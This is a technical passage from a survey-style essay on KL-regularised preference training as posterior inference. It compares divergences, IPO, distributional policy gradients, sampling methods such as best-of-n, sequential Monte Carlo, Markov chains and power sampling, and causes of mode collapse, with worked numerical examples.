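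Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. When raters always choose x₁ over x₂, a larger reward gap always fits the data better, so training pushes the probability of x₂ towards zero whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the model. Every preference looks unanimous when each pair has only one recorded choice. They argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because a separate reward model usually underfits the choices, which keeps its scores finite.

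Their alternative, identity preference optimisation, uses a squared error to train the difference between the two log ratios towards 1/(2β) for each recorded choice. For a single pair at β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the preferred reply over the other by 148 if raters are unanimous, and by 12 if they favour it three to one. The corresponding factors for direct preference optimisation are infinity and 59,000. The target is still a posterior, but its reward is a reply's chance of winning a comparison, which can't exceed one.

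### Distributional policy gradients

Khalifa and colleagues trained their models by lowering the forward KL, an average over texts from the posterior. Since they could not sample from the posterior, they sampled from a model and corrected each text's influence by a ratio of probabilities. When the samples come from the current model, the update is

−∇KL(π*, π) = E_π[ (π*(x)/π(x) − 1) · ∇log π(x) ]

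The ratio averages one over the model's own texts, so the −1 is a baseline, an idea Korbak borrowed from reinforcement learning to make the updates less noisy. If the target is a filtered model, the ratio is zero for every text that fails the filter, so without the baseline these texts would not affect the updates.

The forward KL pushes much harder than the reverse KL to raise the probability of replies that are far less likely under the model than under the posterior. For example, a reply might have a probability of 10% under the posterior and 0.01% under the current model. Its contribution to the average update is its probability under the model times the factor in front of ∇log π(x). This is 0.0001 × log 1,000, or about 0.0007, for the reverse KL, and 0.0001 × 999, or about 0.1, for the forward KL. But the reply appears in only about one sample in 10,000, so most batches miss it, and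 its factor of 999 dominates the few that include it.

Z also no longer cancels, because the ratio contains π*(x) itself. Software can estimate Z from the sampled texts by averaging π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)/π(x).

Khalifa and colleagues' method, generation with distributional control, first finds the weights that define the target. For example, raising the share of biographies about women from 7% to 50% takes a weight of about 13.3 on each biography of a woman. To keep bad updates from spoiling later samples, the method draws texts from a separate copy of the model and replaces that copy only when the current model appears closer to the target.

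When generation depends on a prompt, each prompt has its own posterior and its own Z(p), and training lowers the average KL over prompts. Korbak developed this extension and tested it in 2022 on translation, summarisation and code generation, using T5 and GPT-Neo models that are small by current standards. The tuned models met the stated requirements more often, without the loss of general ability that competing methods caused.

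Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a simpler and widely used technique, also lowers the forward KL. Developers sample from the original model, discard the texts that fail a test and fine-tune on the rest. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) shows that this is equivalent to distributional policy gradients with samples from the original model only. The method needs no ratios and no estimate of Z. However, GPT-2 would have to generate about 2,000 texts to get one that mentions Paris, and repeated training on a small fixed pool leads to overfitting. Sampling from the current model helps with both problems, since more of its texts pass the test as training goes on.

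### Other divergences

The forward and reverse KL both belong to a family called f-divergences:

D_f(π, π*) = Σ π*(x) f(π(x)/π*(x))

Here f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues extended distributional policy gradients to all f-divergences. The factor in front of ∇log π(x) becomes −f′(π(x)/π*(x)), where f′ is the slope of f. The table gives this factor for three kinds of text.

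| Divergence | Model writes it 100 times too rarely | Model writes it 100 times too often | Impossible under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (α = 0) | +99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | +18 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +3.9 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Reverse KL (α = 1) | +4.6 | −4.6 | −∞ |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint (the table leaves out a constant factor). Go, Korbak and colleagues found no divergence that was best for every target, but Jensen–Shannon balanced meeting the target and keeping variety well, and it often did much better than the forward KL. One likely reason is that its factor never becomes extreme for texts that the model overproduces, and it grows slowly for texts that the model underproduces.

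Kruszewski and colleagues used α-divergences, which run from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1, to train models towards the filtered model. Unlike the reverse KL, the divergence to the filtered model is finite for every α below 1. The factor is

[ (π*(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1 ] / (1 − α)

At α = 0.999, the ratio has almost no influence unless it is zero, since 1,000^0.001 is only 1.007. Every passing text therefore gets nearly the same push, which amounts to plain reward maximisation. A low α gives neglected solutions a much larger push.

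They also proved that the divergence splits into a penalty for failing texts and a penalty for getting the mix of passing texts wrong. For the forward KL, with s for the share of the model's texts that pass, the split is

KL(filtered model, π) = −log s + KL(filtered model, π's passing texts)

As α approaches 1, the penalty for failing texts grows without limit, so the pass rate determines which model is closer to the target. In one of their examples, the target gives each of two acceptable replies a probability of 50%. Model A gives each of them 33% and fails the other 34% of the time. Model B gives them 80% and 10% and fails 10% of the time. Model A is closer to the target in forward KL (0.42 versus 0.57), but model B is closer at α = 0.5 (0.58 versus 0.75).

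Kruszewski and colleagues had to cap the factor to keep training stable at low α. They estimated Z from the same four replies per problem that they used for training, so the method needed no more compute than GRPO. Using 128 replies for the estimate gave no clear benefit.

They tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Training used about 10,000 problems. The table shows the percentage of 200 unseen problems that the model solved.

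| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

A higher α generally raised accuracy on one attempt and lowered coverage, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. The trend holds across 13 settings, but small differences, such as the four-problem lead of α = 0.25 over the original model, mean little. The strong result at α = 0.96 also looks partly due to chance, because coverage was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at 0.97.

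Kruszewski and colleagues attribute GRPO's loss of coverage to the reverse KL. But their main GRPO run had no KL penalty, so its objective didn't include the prior. The run with β = 0.1, which minimises a reverse KL to a posterior, kept coverage about as well as the run with α = 0.25 and was nearly as accurate. The experiment therefore supports keeping the prior in the objective at least as much as it supports changing the divergence.

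Both of these models also ended far from their targets on the test problems. At β = 0.1, the exact posterior would succeed at least 98% of the time on any problem that the original model solves once in 256 attempts, yet the trained model's overall success rate was 60.7%. Some of the differences in the table may reflect how fast each objective moves the model rather than where it would end up. Kruszewski and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects, and suggest trying to do so by raising α gradually during training.

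### Flow-based and group-based objectives

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the posterior gives an equation that holds for every reply when π equals π*:

log Z(p) + log(π(x | p)/π0(x | p)) − r(p, x)/β = 0

The left side can therefore serve as an error, and its square as a loss. This loss, called trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks, a method for sampling objects in proportion to a reward. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models, with a small extra network to predict log Z(p), and reported average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics benchmarks.

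The paper presents the method as an alternative to reward maximisation, but it also proves that the method's average gradient matches that of the reverse KL. The final objective includes the reference model in the target, so it has the same target and divergence as RLHF with a KL penalty. Any advantage over a well-tuned KL penalty therefore has to come from the settings or from steadier updates.

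To stop long answers from destabilising training, they divide the log-probabilities by the answer's length, which also changes the target. If every answer has T tokens, setting the adjusted error to zero gives the posterior with β divided by T. With 1,000 tokens and a yes-or-no reward, this is practically the filtered model. If answers differ in length, the division also changes the mix of correct answers.

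*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the network for log Z(p) contributed nothing. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2% when random numbers replaced the network's output and 35.6% with the original method. This is because, when the texts come from the current model, any number that does not depend on the text cancels from the average update, so a wrong value for log Z(p) adds only noise. But the noise could be severe. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

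Liu and colleagues instead estimate log Z(p) by averaging r/β − log(π/π0) over the replies already sampled for the prompt, and they cap unusually large errors. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.9%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. Without the cap it reached 37.0%, so nearly half of the lead over GRPO depends on a stability measure rather than on the target. With a 235-billion-parameter model, their method reached 83.4% after 30 training steps, compared with 82.4% for GRPO after 100.

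In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) match probabilities only within each group of sampled replies. They turn the group's rewards into target shares by exponentiating and rescaling them, do the same with the model's length-adjusted log-probabilities, and add the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. They describe this as an approximation to the forward KL. However, the targets leave out the reference model, so two replies with equal rewards have equal targets even if the prior favours one by a thousand to one. A solution that the model never samples also has no effect on the loss, whereas the true forward KL would penalise the model for missing it.

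On a benchmark of hard optimisation puzzles, their models scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This suggests that the added term helps a model find better solutions, but it isn't evidence that the model comes closer to the posterior.

### Posteriors that a token-by-token model cannot represent

A language model has to choose each token before it has written the rest of the text. For the posterior, the right probability of a next token t after the text so far, s, is

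π*(t | s) = π0(t | s) · V(s, t)/V(s)

where V is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all the ways in which the prior might finish the text. Suppose a text must mention Paris and begins "Our flight lands in". The prior gives "Paris" 2%, and if another word comes next, there is a 0.1% chance that Paris appears later. The filtered model then writes "Paris" with a probability of 95%. To match it, a network must in effect predict V at every token.

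For some requirements, no network of practical size can do this. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that a requirement can be easy to check on a finished text but extremely hard to anticipate while writing it. For example, a text might have to state a logic puzzle and then give a solution. Checking the solution is quick, but while writing the puzzle, the model would have to determine whether it has one. Under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, no model whose size and computing time grow at a moderate rate with the length of the text can do this for every puzzle, however much training data it is given.

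Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) apply this limit to alignment in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. They conclude that training alone can't in general produce a model that always meets a requirement and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original, so they combine training with a check on finished texts. Dymetman adds that training may be unable to produce such a model even when the requirement is as simple as including a certain word.

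When a model cannot match the target distribution exactly, the choice of divergence determines which approximation training produces. Dymetman shows this with three-token texts from a three-token vocabulary, where a text passes if its first and last tokens match. The original model passes 35% of the time. The tuned model's last token depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot check for a match directly. At β = 0.2, training on the reverse KL gives 97% of the probability to the three texts that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it gives 97% to one of them. The filtered model would give about half of its probability to the other six passing texts, which both tuned models neglect. The best tuned model by forward KL keeps much more variety, but only 39% of its texts pass.

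Modern language models can use all of the preceding text, so this handicap doesn't apply to them. They still have to account for how the text could continue, but the results of Lin and colleagues concern worst cases and don't establish how large the error is for ordinary preferences. With a requirement such as politeness, the text so far is usually enough to predict whether the rest will comply, so a large network can probably come close to the posterior. The limit is more likely to matter for long proofs and programs, where one early choice can rule out every correct ending.

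## Sampling from the posterior without changing the weights

Developers can sample from the posterior by using extra computation on each reply, instead of training a network to approximate it. Several methods for doing this converge to the exact posterior as the computation grows, and developers can also use one of them to measure how far a trained model is from the posterior.

### Prompting

Prompting conditions a language model without any approximation. With a prompt C in front, the model samples from π0(x | C) instead of π0(x).

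The experiments in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompt improved larger models' results on a test of harmlessness. It made small models worse at programming but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

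Fine-tuning on a prompt has a different effect from conditioning on it. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. Context distillation, which the same paper introduced, trains the effect of conditioning into the weights. It minimises KL(π0(x | C), π(x)) on texts from a large corpus, so that the new model predicts without the prompt what the original model predicted with it. This is a forward KL, with the prompted model as the posterior. Distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did, although people who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

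As evidence, a prompt C multiplies the probability of a reply x by π0(x | C)/π0(x), which depends on what tends to follow such words in the training text. A prompt that announces an honest expert's answer therefore favours whatever usually follows such announcements, including advertisements and fiction. A reward model scores the reply itself, so it can capture preferences that are hard to put into words, but it adds its own errors. Developers can also adjust the strength of the score through β, which they can't do with a prompt's wording.

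It is harder to sample replies conditioned on a score than on a prompt, because the score exists only once the reply is complete. Conditioning on later text is similarly hard, because a model filling a gap before a given ending has to account for that ending from the first token.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from the posterior exactly. Let w(x) = exp(r(x)/β), and let M be a number that no weight exceeds. The software draws a reply x from the prior π0, keeps it with probability w(x)/M, and otherwise tries again. Each attempt produces the reply x with probability π0(x)w(x)/M, which is proportional to the posterior. Summing over all replies gives an acceptance rate of Z/M, so the expected number of attempts is M/Z.

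In the four-reply example at β = 1, Z is 0.365 and the largest weight is 0.9, so a reply takes 2.5 attempts on average. At β = 0.1, Z is 0.034 and the largest weight is 0.35, so it takes about 10.

For a yes-or-no test, the acceptance rate is the share A of the prior's texts that pass. The filtered model's KL divergence from the prior is log(1/A), so the expected number of attempts is the exponential of the divergence. A divergence of 5 nats takes about 150 attempts, 10 nats take 22,000, and 20 nats take 485 million. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the number of attempts can also be used to estimate the divergence. If attempt k is the first to pass, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) equals the KL divergence on average.

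M is hard to find for a trained reward model because no one knows the highest score the network would give to any possible text. If M is too low, the samples no longer follow the posterior exactly.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n replies from the prior, doesn't need M. Suppose that no two replies tie and that each has a tiny prior probability. Let u be the share of the prior's replies that score lower than x. For x to win, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must score lower, so the probability of returning x is

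π0(x) · n · u^(n−1)

This is also an exact posterior, but it conditions on a different event, in which a judge who always picks the higher score prefers x to each of n − 1 random samples.

The KL divergence from the prior follows directly. Among draws from the prior, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so among the winners it has density n · u^(n−1). The average of log u under that density is −1/n, which gives

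KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound. If the prior gives two replies a probability of 50% each, selection can move the model at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the prior, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include duplicates.

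The table compares best-of-16 with the exponential posterior at a similar divergence, using the four-reply example.

| Reply | Prior | Posterior, β = 0.1 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 5% | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| KL from the prior, in nats | 0 | 1.72 | 1.70 |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the posterior also uses their size. If reply 4 were acceptable 99% of the time instead of 90%, its posterior probability would rise to 73%, but the last column would not change. Best-of-n also can't make any reply more than n times as probable as before, however high its score.

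Despite these differences, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods give very similar win rates against the prior at the same divergence. Best-of-16 wins up to 94% of the time, as judged by the reward. A filter with the same divergence of 1.84 nats keeps the top 16% of replies and wins 92% of the time. The filter needs only 6.3 attempts on average, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

Increasing n does not bring best-of-n closer to a fixed posterior. It strengthens the update, as a smaller β does, and so it can over-optimise an imperfect reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the quality of the chosen reply can fall once n is too large. They also prove a limit on every method that samples from the prior and scores the results. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the prior's replies, and let C be the average of π(x)/π0(x)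 over the replies of some better model π. In the worst case, any such method falls short of π's true reward by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

If π is a filtered model that keeps one reply in 10,000, C is 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the shortfall can then be 0.25. An average squared error of 0.0001 allows an error of 1 on one reply in 10,000, and strong selection will pick those replies. Huang and colleagues propose a form of rejection sampling that penalises large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n declined as n grew, but the accuracy of their method did not.

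### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling and best-of-n complete every text before scoring it. Sequential Monte Carlo saves computation by dropping unpromising texts early. The version in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned look-ahead function, ψ, to estimate V, the average weight of the prior's possible endings. The basic procedure has four steps:

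1. Start K copies of the text and add a token to each, drawn from the prior.
2. Give each copy the weight ψ(text with the new token)/ψ(text without it).
3. Draw K new copies from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to these weights. Promising beginnings multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete, using the true exp(r(x)/β) instead of ψ for the finished texts. Then pick one text with a probability proportional to its final weight.

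In the earlier example, the text must mention Paris and begins "Our flight lands in". About two of 100 copies continue with "Paris". These have a V of 1 and the other 98 have a V of 0.001, so after step 3 about 95 of the 100 copies contain "Paris", as the filtered model requires.

Because the last step uses the true reward, the samples approach the posterior as K grows even if ψ is inaccurate. An inaccurate ψ only increases the number of copies needed. Zhao and colleagues train ψ by raising its value on the beginnings of texts from the posterior (or an approximation to it) and lowering it on beginnings where its current value is too high.

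A trained ψ can also adjust the probabilities of the next token directly. Zhao and colleagues tested this by generating stories that a classifier judged more than 99% likely to be toxic, since developers can use rare bad outputs to test and train models. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one such story. Sequential Monte Carlo with tokens drawn from the prior produced nearly exact samples given enough copies, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer copies when it adjusted the token probabilities with ψ.

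### Measuring a model's distance from the posterior

Sequential Monte Carlo can also measure how well training has approximated the posterior. In the earlier formula for a model's reverse KL from the posterior, every term except log Z can be estimated from the model's own samples. Multiplying the average weights from every step of sequential Monte Carlo gives an estimate that equals Z on average. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, which gives a lower bound on log Z. To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the posterior among the K copies and never drop it, which makes the logarithm too high on average. The bounds get closer as K increases.

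Rejection sampling can draw exact samples from the posterior if the target isn't too rare. When the task is to fill a gap before a given ending, a simpler method is to have the model write a whole text and treat its last part as the given ending. The first part is then an exact sample from the posterior for that ending.

Zhao and colleagues measured two training methods, PPO (which lowers the reverse KL) and distributional policy gradients (which lower the forward KL). They also measured single samples from a model whose token probabilities are adjusted by ψ. The toxic-story and gap-filling tasks used a very small story-writing model, and the one-star-review task used GPT-2 Medium. The table gives the distances in nats.

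| Task | Divergence | PPO | Distributional policy gradients | Adjusted by ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | Reverse KL | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| | Forward KL | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| One-star reviews | Reverse KL | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| | Forward KL | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Filling a 15-token gap | Reverse KL | 19.4 | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| | Forward KL | 14.1 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

On the toxic stories, all three methods came fairly close to the posterior. PPO had the lowest reverse KL, and the two methods that minimise a forward KL had the lowest forward KLs. PPO's forward KL of 1.32 nats means that a typical text from the posterior is 3.7 times less probable under the PPO model than under the posterior. In the gap-filling task, the same factor is about 1.3 million for PPO and 130 for distributional policy gradients. PPO was at a disadvantage there because the other two methods trained on exact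 samples from the posterior.

### Markov chain sampling

A Markov chain method starts with one reply and keeps revising it. In *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), each step picks a random position in the current reply and has the model rewrite everything from there on. The method accepts the new reply with probability

min{1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/β) · (length of old)/(length of new)}

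and otherwise keeps the old one. At β = 0.5, the chain always accepts a better reply of the same length, and it accepts one that scores a point less 14% of the time. If this continues for long enough, the chain visits each reply as often as the posterior prescribes. The prior's probabilities cancel from the formula because the prior itself writes the revisions. The method therefore works even if a company gives outsiders access only to a model's text.

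Faria and Smith started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. They ran 1,024 steps per question and chose the answer by a vote among the replies in the chain. Average accuracy on five test sets was 67.1%, compared with 62.3% for a vote among 1,024 ordinary samples and 53.5% for best-of-1,024. A vote among samples from a version trained with direct preference optimisation reached 65.6%. The chain's lead over that version came from a truthfulness test and a mathematics test, and the trained version was slightly ahead on the other three.

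These results are not evidence that the chain had reached the posterior. Faria and Smith also tried a weighted vote, in which each ordinary sample counts in proportion to exp(r(x)/β). With enough samples, the two methods should agree, but the weighted vote averaged only 59.2%, so at least one of them must have been far from its limit.

Each step rewrites half of the reply on average, so 1,024 steps generate about as many tokens as 512 ordinary replies. The steps also have to run one after another, which makes the user wait. Preference training takes a lot of compute too, but developers do it once rather than for every question.

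### Power sampling

Power sampling uses no reward model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from a distribution proportional to π0(x)^α, with α = 4. This is the posterior for the reward log π0(x) at β = 1/3, so the only evidence for a text is its probability under the prior. Human raters' typicality bias has the same mathematical form.

This helps only if more probable texts tend to be better. In the four-reply example, where the most common reply is the worst, α = 4 would raise that reply's probability from 50% to 88%. For mathematics and programming, Karan and Du expect a base model's more probable solutions to be correct more often.

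Low-temperature sampling, the usual way to favour probable tokens, raises each next-token probability to the power α separately, so it doesn't sample from the power distribution. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with method B and then splits evenly between two endings. For α = 4, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it chooses A only 16% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 2 × 0.3⁴, so it chooses A 61% of the time, because the complete solution that uses A is the most probable one.

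Karan and Du build each answer in blocks of 192 tokens. For each block, they make ten attempts to revise the text so far, using a method much like Faria and Smith's. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, when it gives one answer per question. GRPO training used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
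|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling also kept the base model's ability to solve more of the mathematics problems when given many attempts, an ability that GRPO partly removed. Power sampling's largest reported advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points in programming with the model Phi-3.5-mini, is less informative because GRPO had made that model worse at programming.

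Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics problems, where answers averaged 679 tokens. This factor grows in proportion to the length of the answer. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), part of this computation is wasted because the standard method picks its revision points uniformly, while the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies sequential Monte Carlo to the same target and reports running 7 to 40 times faster, with equal or better accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

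The gains may not extend to harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling solved 10.0%, the same as standard sampling at a moderately low temperature, while always choosing the most probable token solved 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8%, standard sampling solved 9.6%, and always choosing the most probable token solved 13.3%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Base models tend to give repeated text a high probability, so this looks like over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, in this case likelihood.

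### How much reweighting alone supplies

None of these sampling methods changes what the network has learned, so any gain comes from choosing differently among texts it could already produce. On MATH500, GRPO added 28.9 points, power sampling added 25.2, and low temperature alone added 19.4. For this model, most of GRPO's improvement in single answers was therefore available without training or any information about which answers were correct. That fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more likely. The AIME results are a reason not to generalise from this, although we can't tell from them whether the target distribution was poor or the sampler failed to reach it.

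The evidence on alignment is narrower. Faria and Smith replaced only preference training, since their model had already learned from demonstrations. They tested mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not how the model handles harmful requests. The prompting experiments measured harmlessness and toxicity. Conditioning on fourteen conversations helped noticeably on these measures, though the researchers called the effect modest compared with the overall goal of alignment.

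Rare replies remain a practical obstacle, as they are for training. A look-ahead function can find them with less compute than rejection sampling, but developers must first train it on data that includes such replies.

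## Where reinforcement learning in practice departs from the posterior

Models trained with a KL penalty often lose variety, even though the penalty should prevent collapse. The only optimum of the penalised objective is the posterior, which gives some probability to every text the prior allows. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes the drop in success over many attempts, discussed earlier, as frequent in RLVR. One reason for the loss of variety is that the posterior itself can have very little.

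### Targets that are already concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training at common settings, with unlimited compute and perfect optimisation, would usually produce a model that gives nearly all its probability to one kind of reply.

By the rule for odds given earlier, if the prior gives two replies equal probability, the posterior favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of exp(gap/β). At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 produces a factor with 44 digits. A trained reward model rarely gives two replies exactly the same score, so at this β the posterior usually makes one far more probable than the other.

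As β falls, a difference in reward soon outweighs a strong preference in the prior. In one of their simulations, a reply with a reward of 0.75 is 6.7 times as probable under the prior as one with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely under the posterior at β = 0.132, but at β = 0.01 the higher-reward reply is ten billion times as likely as the other.

With yes-or-no rewards, the posterior keeps the prior's proportions among correct replies, however lopsided they are. GX-Chen and colleagues count a lopsided posterior as collapse too, because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward reply has a high probability.

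By that standard, many priors have collapsed before reinforcement learning begins. Conditioning on correctness keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers, so they stay as varied as they were. The argument therefore explains a loss of variety under graded rewards, but not why a model trained with yes-or-no rewards would solve fewer problems over many attempts than its base model. Wu and colleagues proved that exact reweighting cannot cause such a drop.

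GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Their method picks a threshold for good replies and takes the most probable good reply, z, as an anchor. Every other good reply x then receives the reward

r(z) + β log(π0(z)/π0(x))

π0(x) now cancels in the formula for the posterior, so all good replies have the same weight, π0(z) exp(r(z)/β). The researchers report better quality and diversity in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the prior no longer distinguishes between good replies. A garbled text that the checker wrongly accepts has the same target probability as a clear and correct one, so the method loses much of the protection that a prior can offer against a faulty reward.

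A concentrated target also harms calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.1 only because it looks more plausible. At β = 0.05, the posterior gives A about 95%. If the score contains no information that the prior lacked, A is still correct only 70% of the time, so the model is overconfident even though training has reached its target exactly. In an early example of lost calibration, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so.

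### Collapse away from the target

Training can also lose variety that the target retains. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible replies, to which the original model gives probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The first three replies pass a test. He compares the filtered model with three other candidates. The last three columns give the penalised reward, J, for each.

| Model | Probabilities of the five replies | Pass rate | KL from the original | J, β = 0.1 | J, β = 0.05 | J, β = 0.01 |
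|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 20%, 44%, 36%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.965 | 0.993 |
| Varied | 18.6%, 40.9%, 33.5%, 2.8%, 4.2% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.926 |
| Concentrated | 5%, 5%, 88%, 1%, 1% | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.968 |
| One reply only | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.885 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest J in every column. If the network cannot represent it, the best of the other three depends on β. The varied model is by far the closest to the filtered one, but it fails 7% of the time. Below β = 0.064, the concentrated model has a higher J than the varied one. Below β = 0.019, a model that gives only the first reply has a higher J than both, although the first reply was the rarest of the three that pass.

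An autoregressive network can easily learn to produce one text that passes the filter, since it only has to memorise one token at each position. Matching the filtered model is much harder, for the reasons given earlier. Dymetman concludes that a small β tends to push imperfect models towards a few valid outputs, though he presents this as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem.

He also tried the three-token experiment described earlier with a model that, unlike the first, could represent the target. With a small β, training from the original model still collapsed to almost a single output, because the early pull towards passing texts was so strong. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the problem substantially, which suggests that developers who want a small β should lower it gradually.

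Those calculations used exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from a few replies, which introduces another cause of collapse. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulates a model with 300 possible replies. Two groups of 20 replies represent two correct ways to solve a problem. Both ways start with equal probability and earn equal rewards.

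With 8, 16 or 32 samples per update, one method became more likely than the others by chance, and the imbalance was generally worse with fewer samples. Each update reinforces the correct replies that are sampled. Since probabilities sum to one, a method missing from the sample tends to become less likely, which makes it more likely to be missing next time. A method with a probability of 10% has a 43% chance of being absent from eight samples.

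In another 900 runs, some of which started with unequal methods, the objective included a KL penalty with β = 0.01 or 0.05. In 92% of the runs, one method fell below one expected sample per update within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those methods recovered in the next 200 steps. The posterior would have kept both methods in their original proportions, but the penalty enforces this very weakly. The penalty for abandoning one of two equally likely methods is β log 2, which is 0.007 at β = 0.01, while the reward for a correct answer is 1.

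Li and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on mathematics. GRPO raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.9% to 24.8% with one attempt, but only from 44.2% to 45.4% with eight. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.2 points with one attempt and 0.3 with eight. On school mathematics problems, both models solved slightly fewer within eight attempts than they had before training.

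Their remedy stores varied correct solutions from the original model and trains on a solution again whenever it becomes less probable than it was at the start. This raised the smaller model's average with eight attempts to 46.9%, 1.5 points above GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, where the difference is three problems, so the simulation supports their explanation of the problem more strongly than these scores support the remedy.

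### The penalty as coded

So far, the argument has assumed that the software computes the penalty's gradient correctly. Much of the code in use does not. Write ρ(x) = π0(x)/π(x) for the ratio of a text's probability under the reference model to its probability under the current model. Two common estimates of KL(π, π0) from a sampled text are

K1(x) = −log ρ(x)

K3(x) = ρ(x) − 1 − log ρ(x)

The average of ρ over texts from π is one, so both estimates equal the KL divergence on average. Programmers often prefer K3 because it is less noisy.

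A correct estimate of a quantity need not have a correct gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for each text and which texts the model samples, so the full gradient of the average of an estimate k has two parts:

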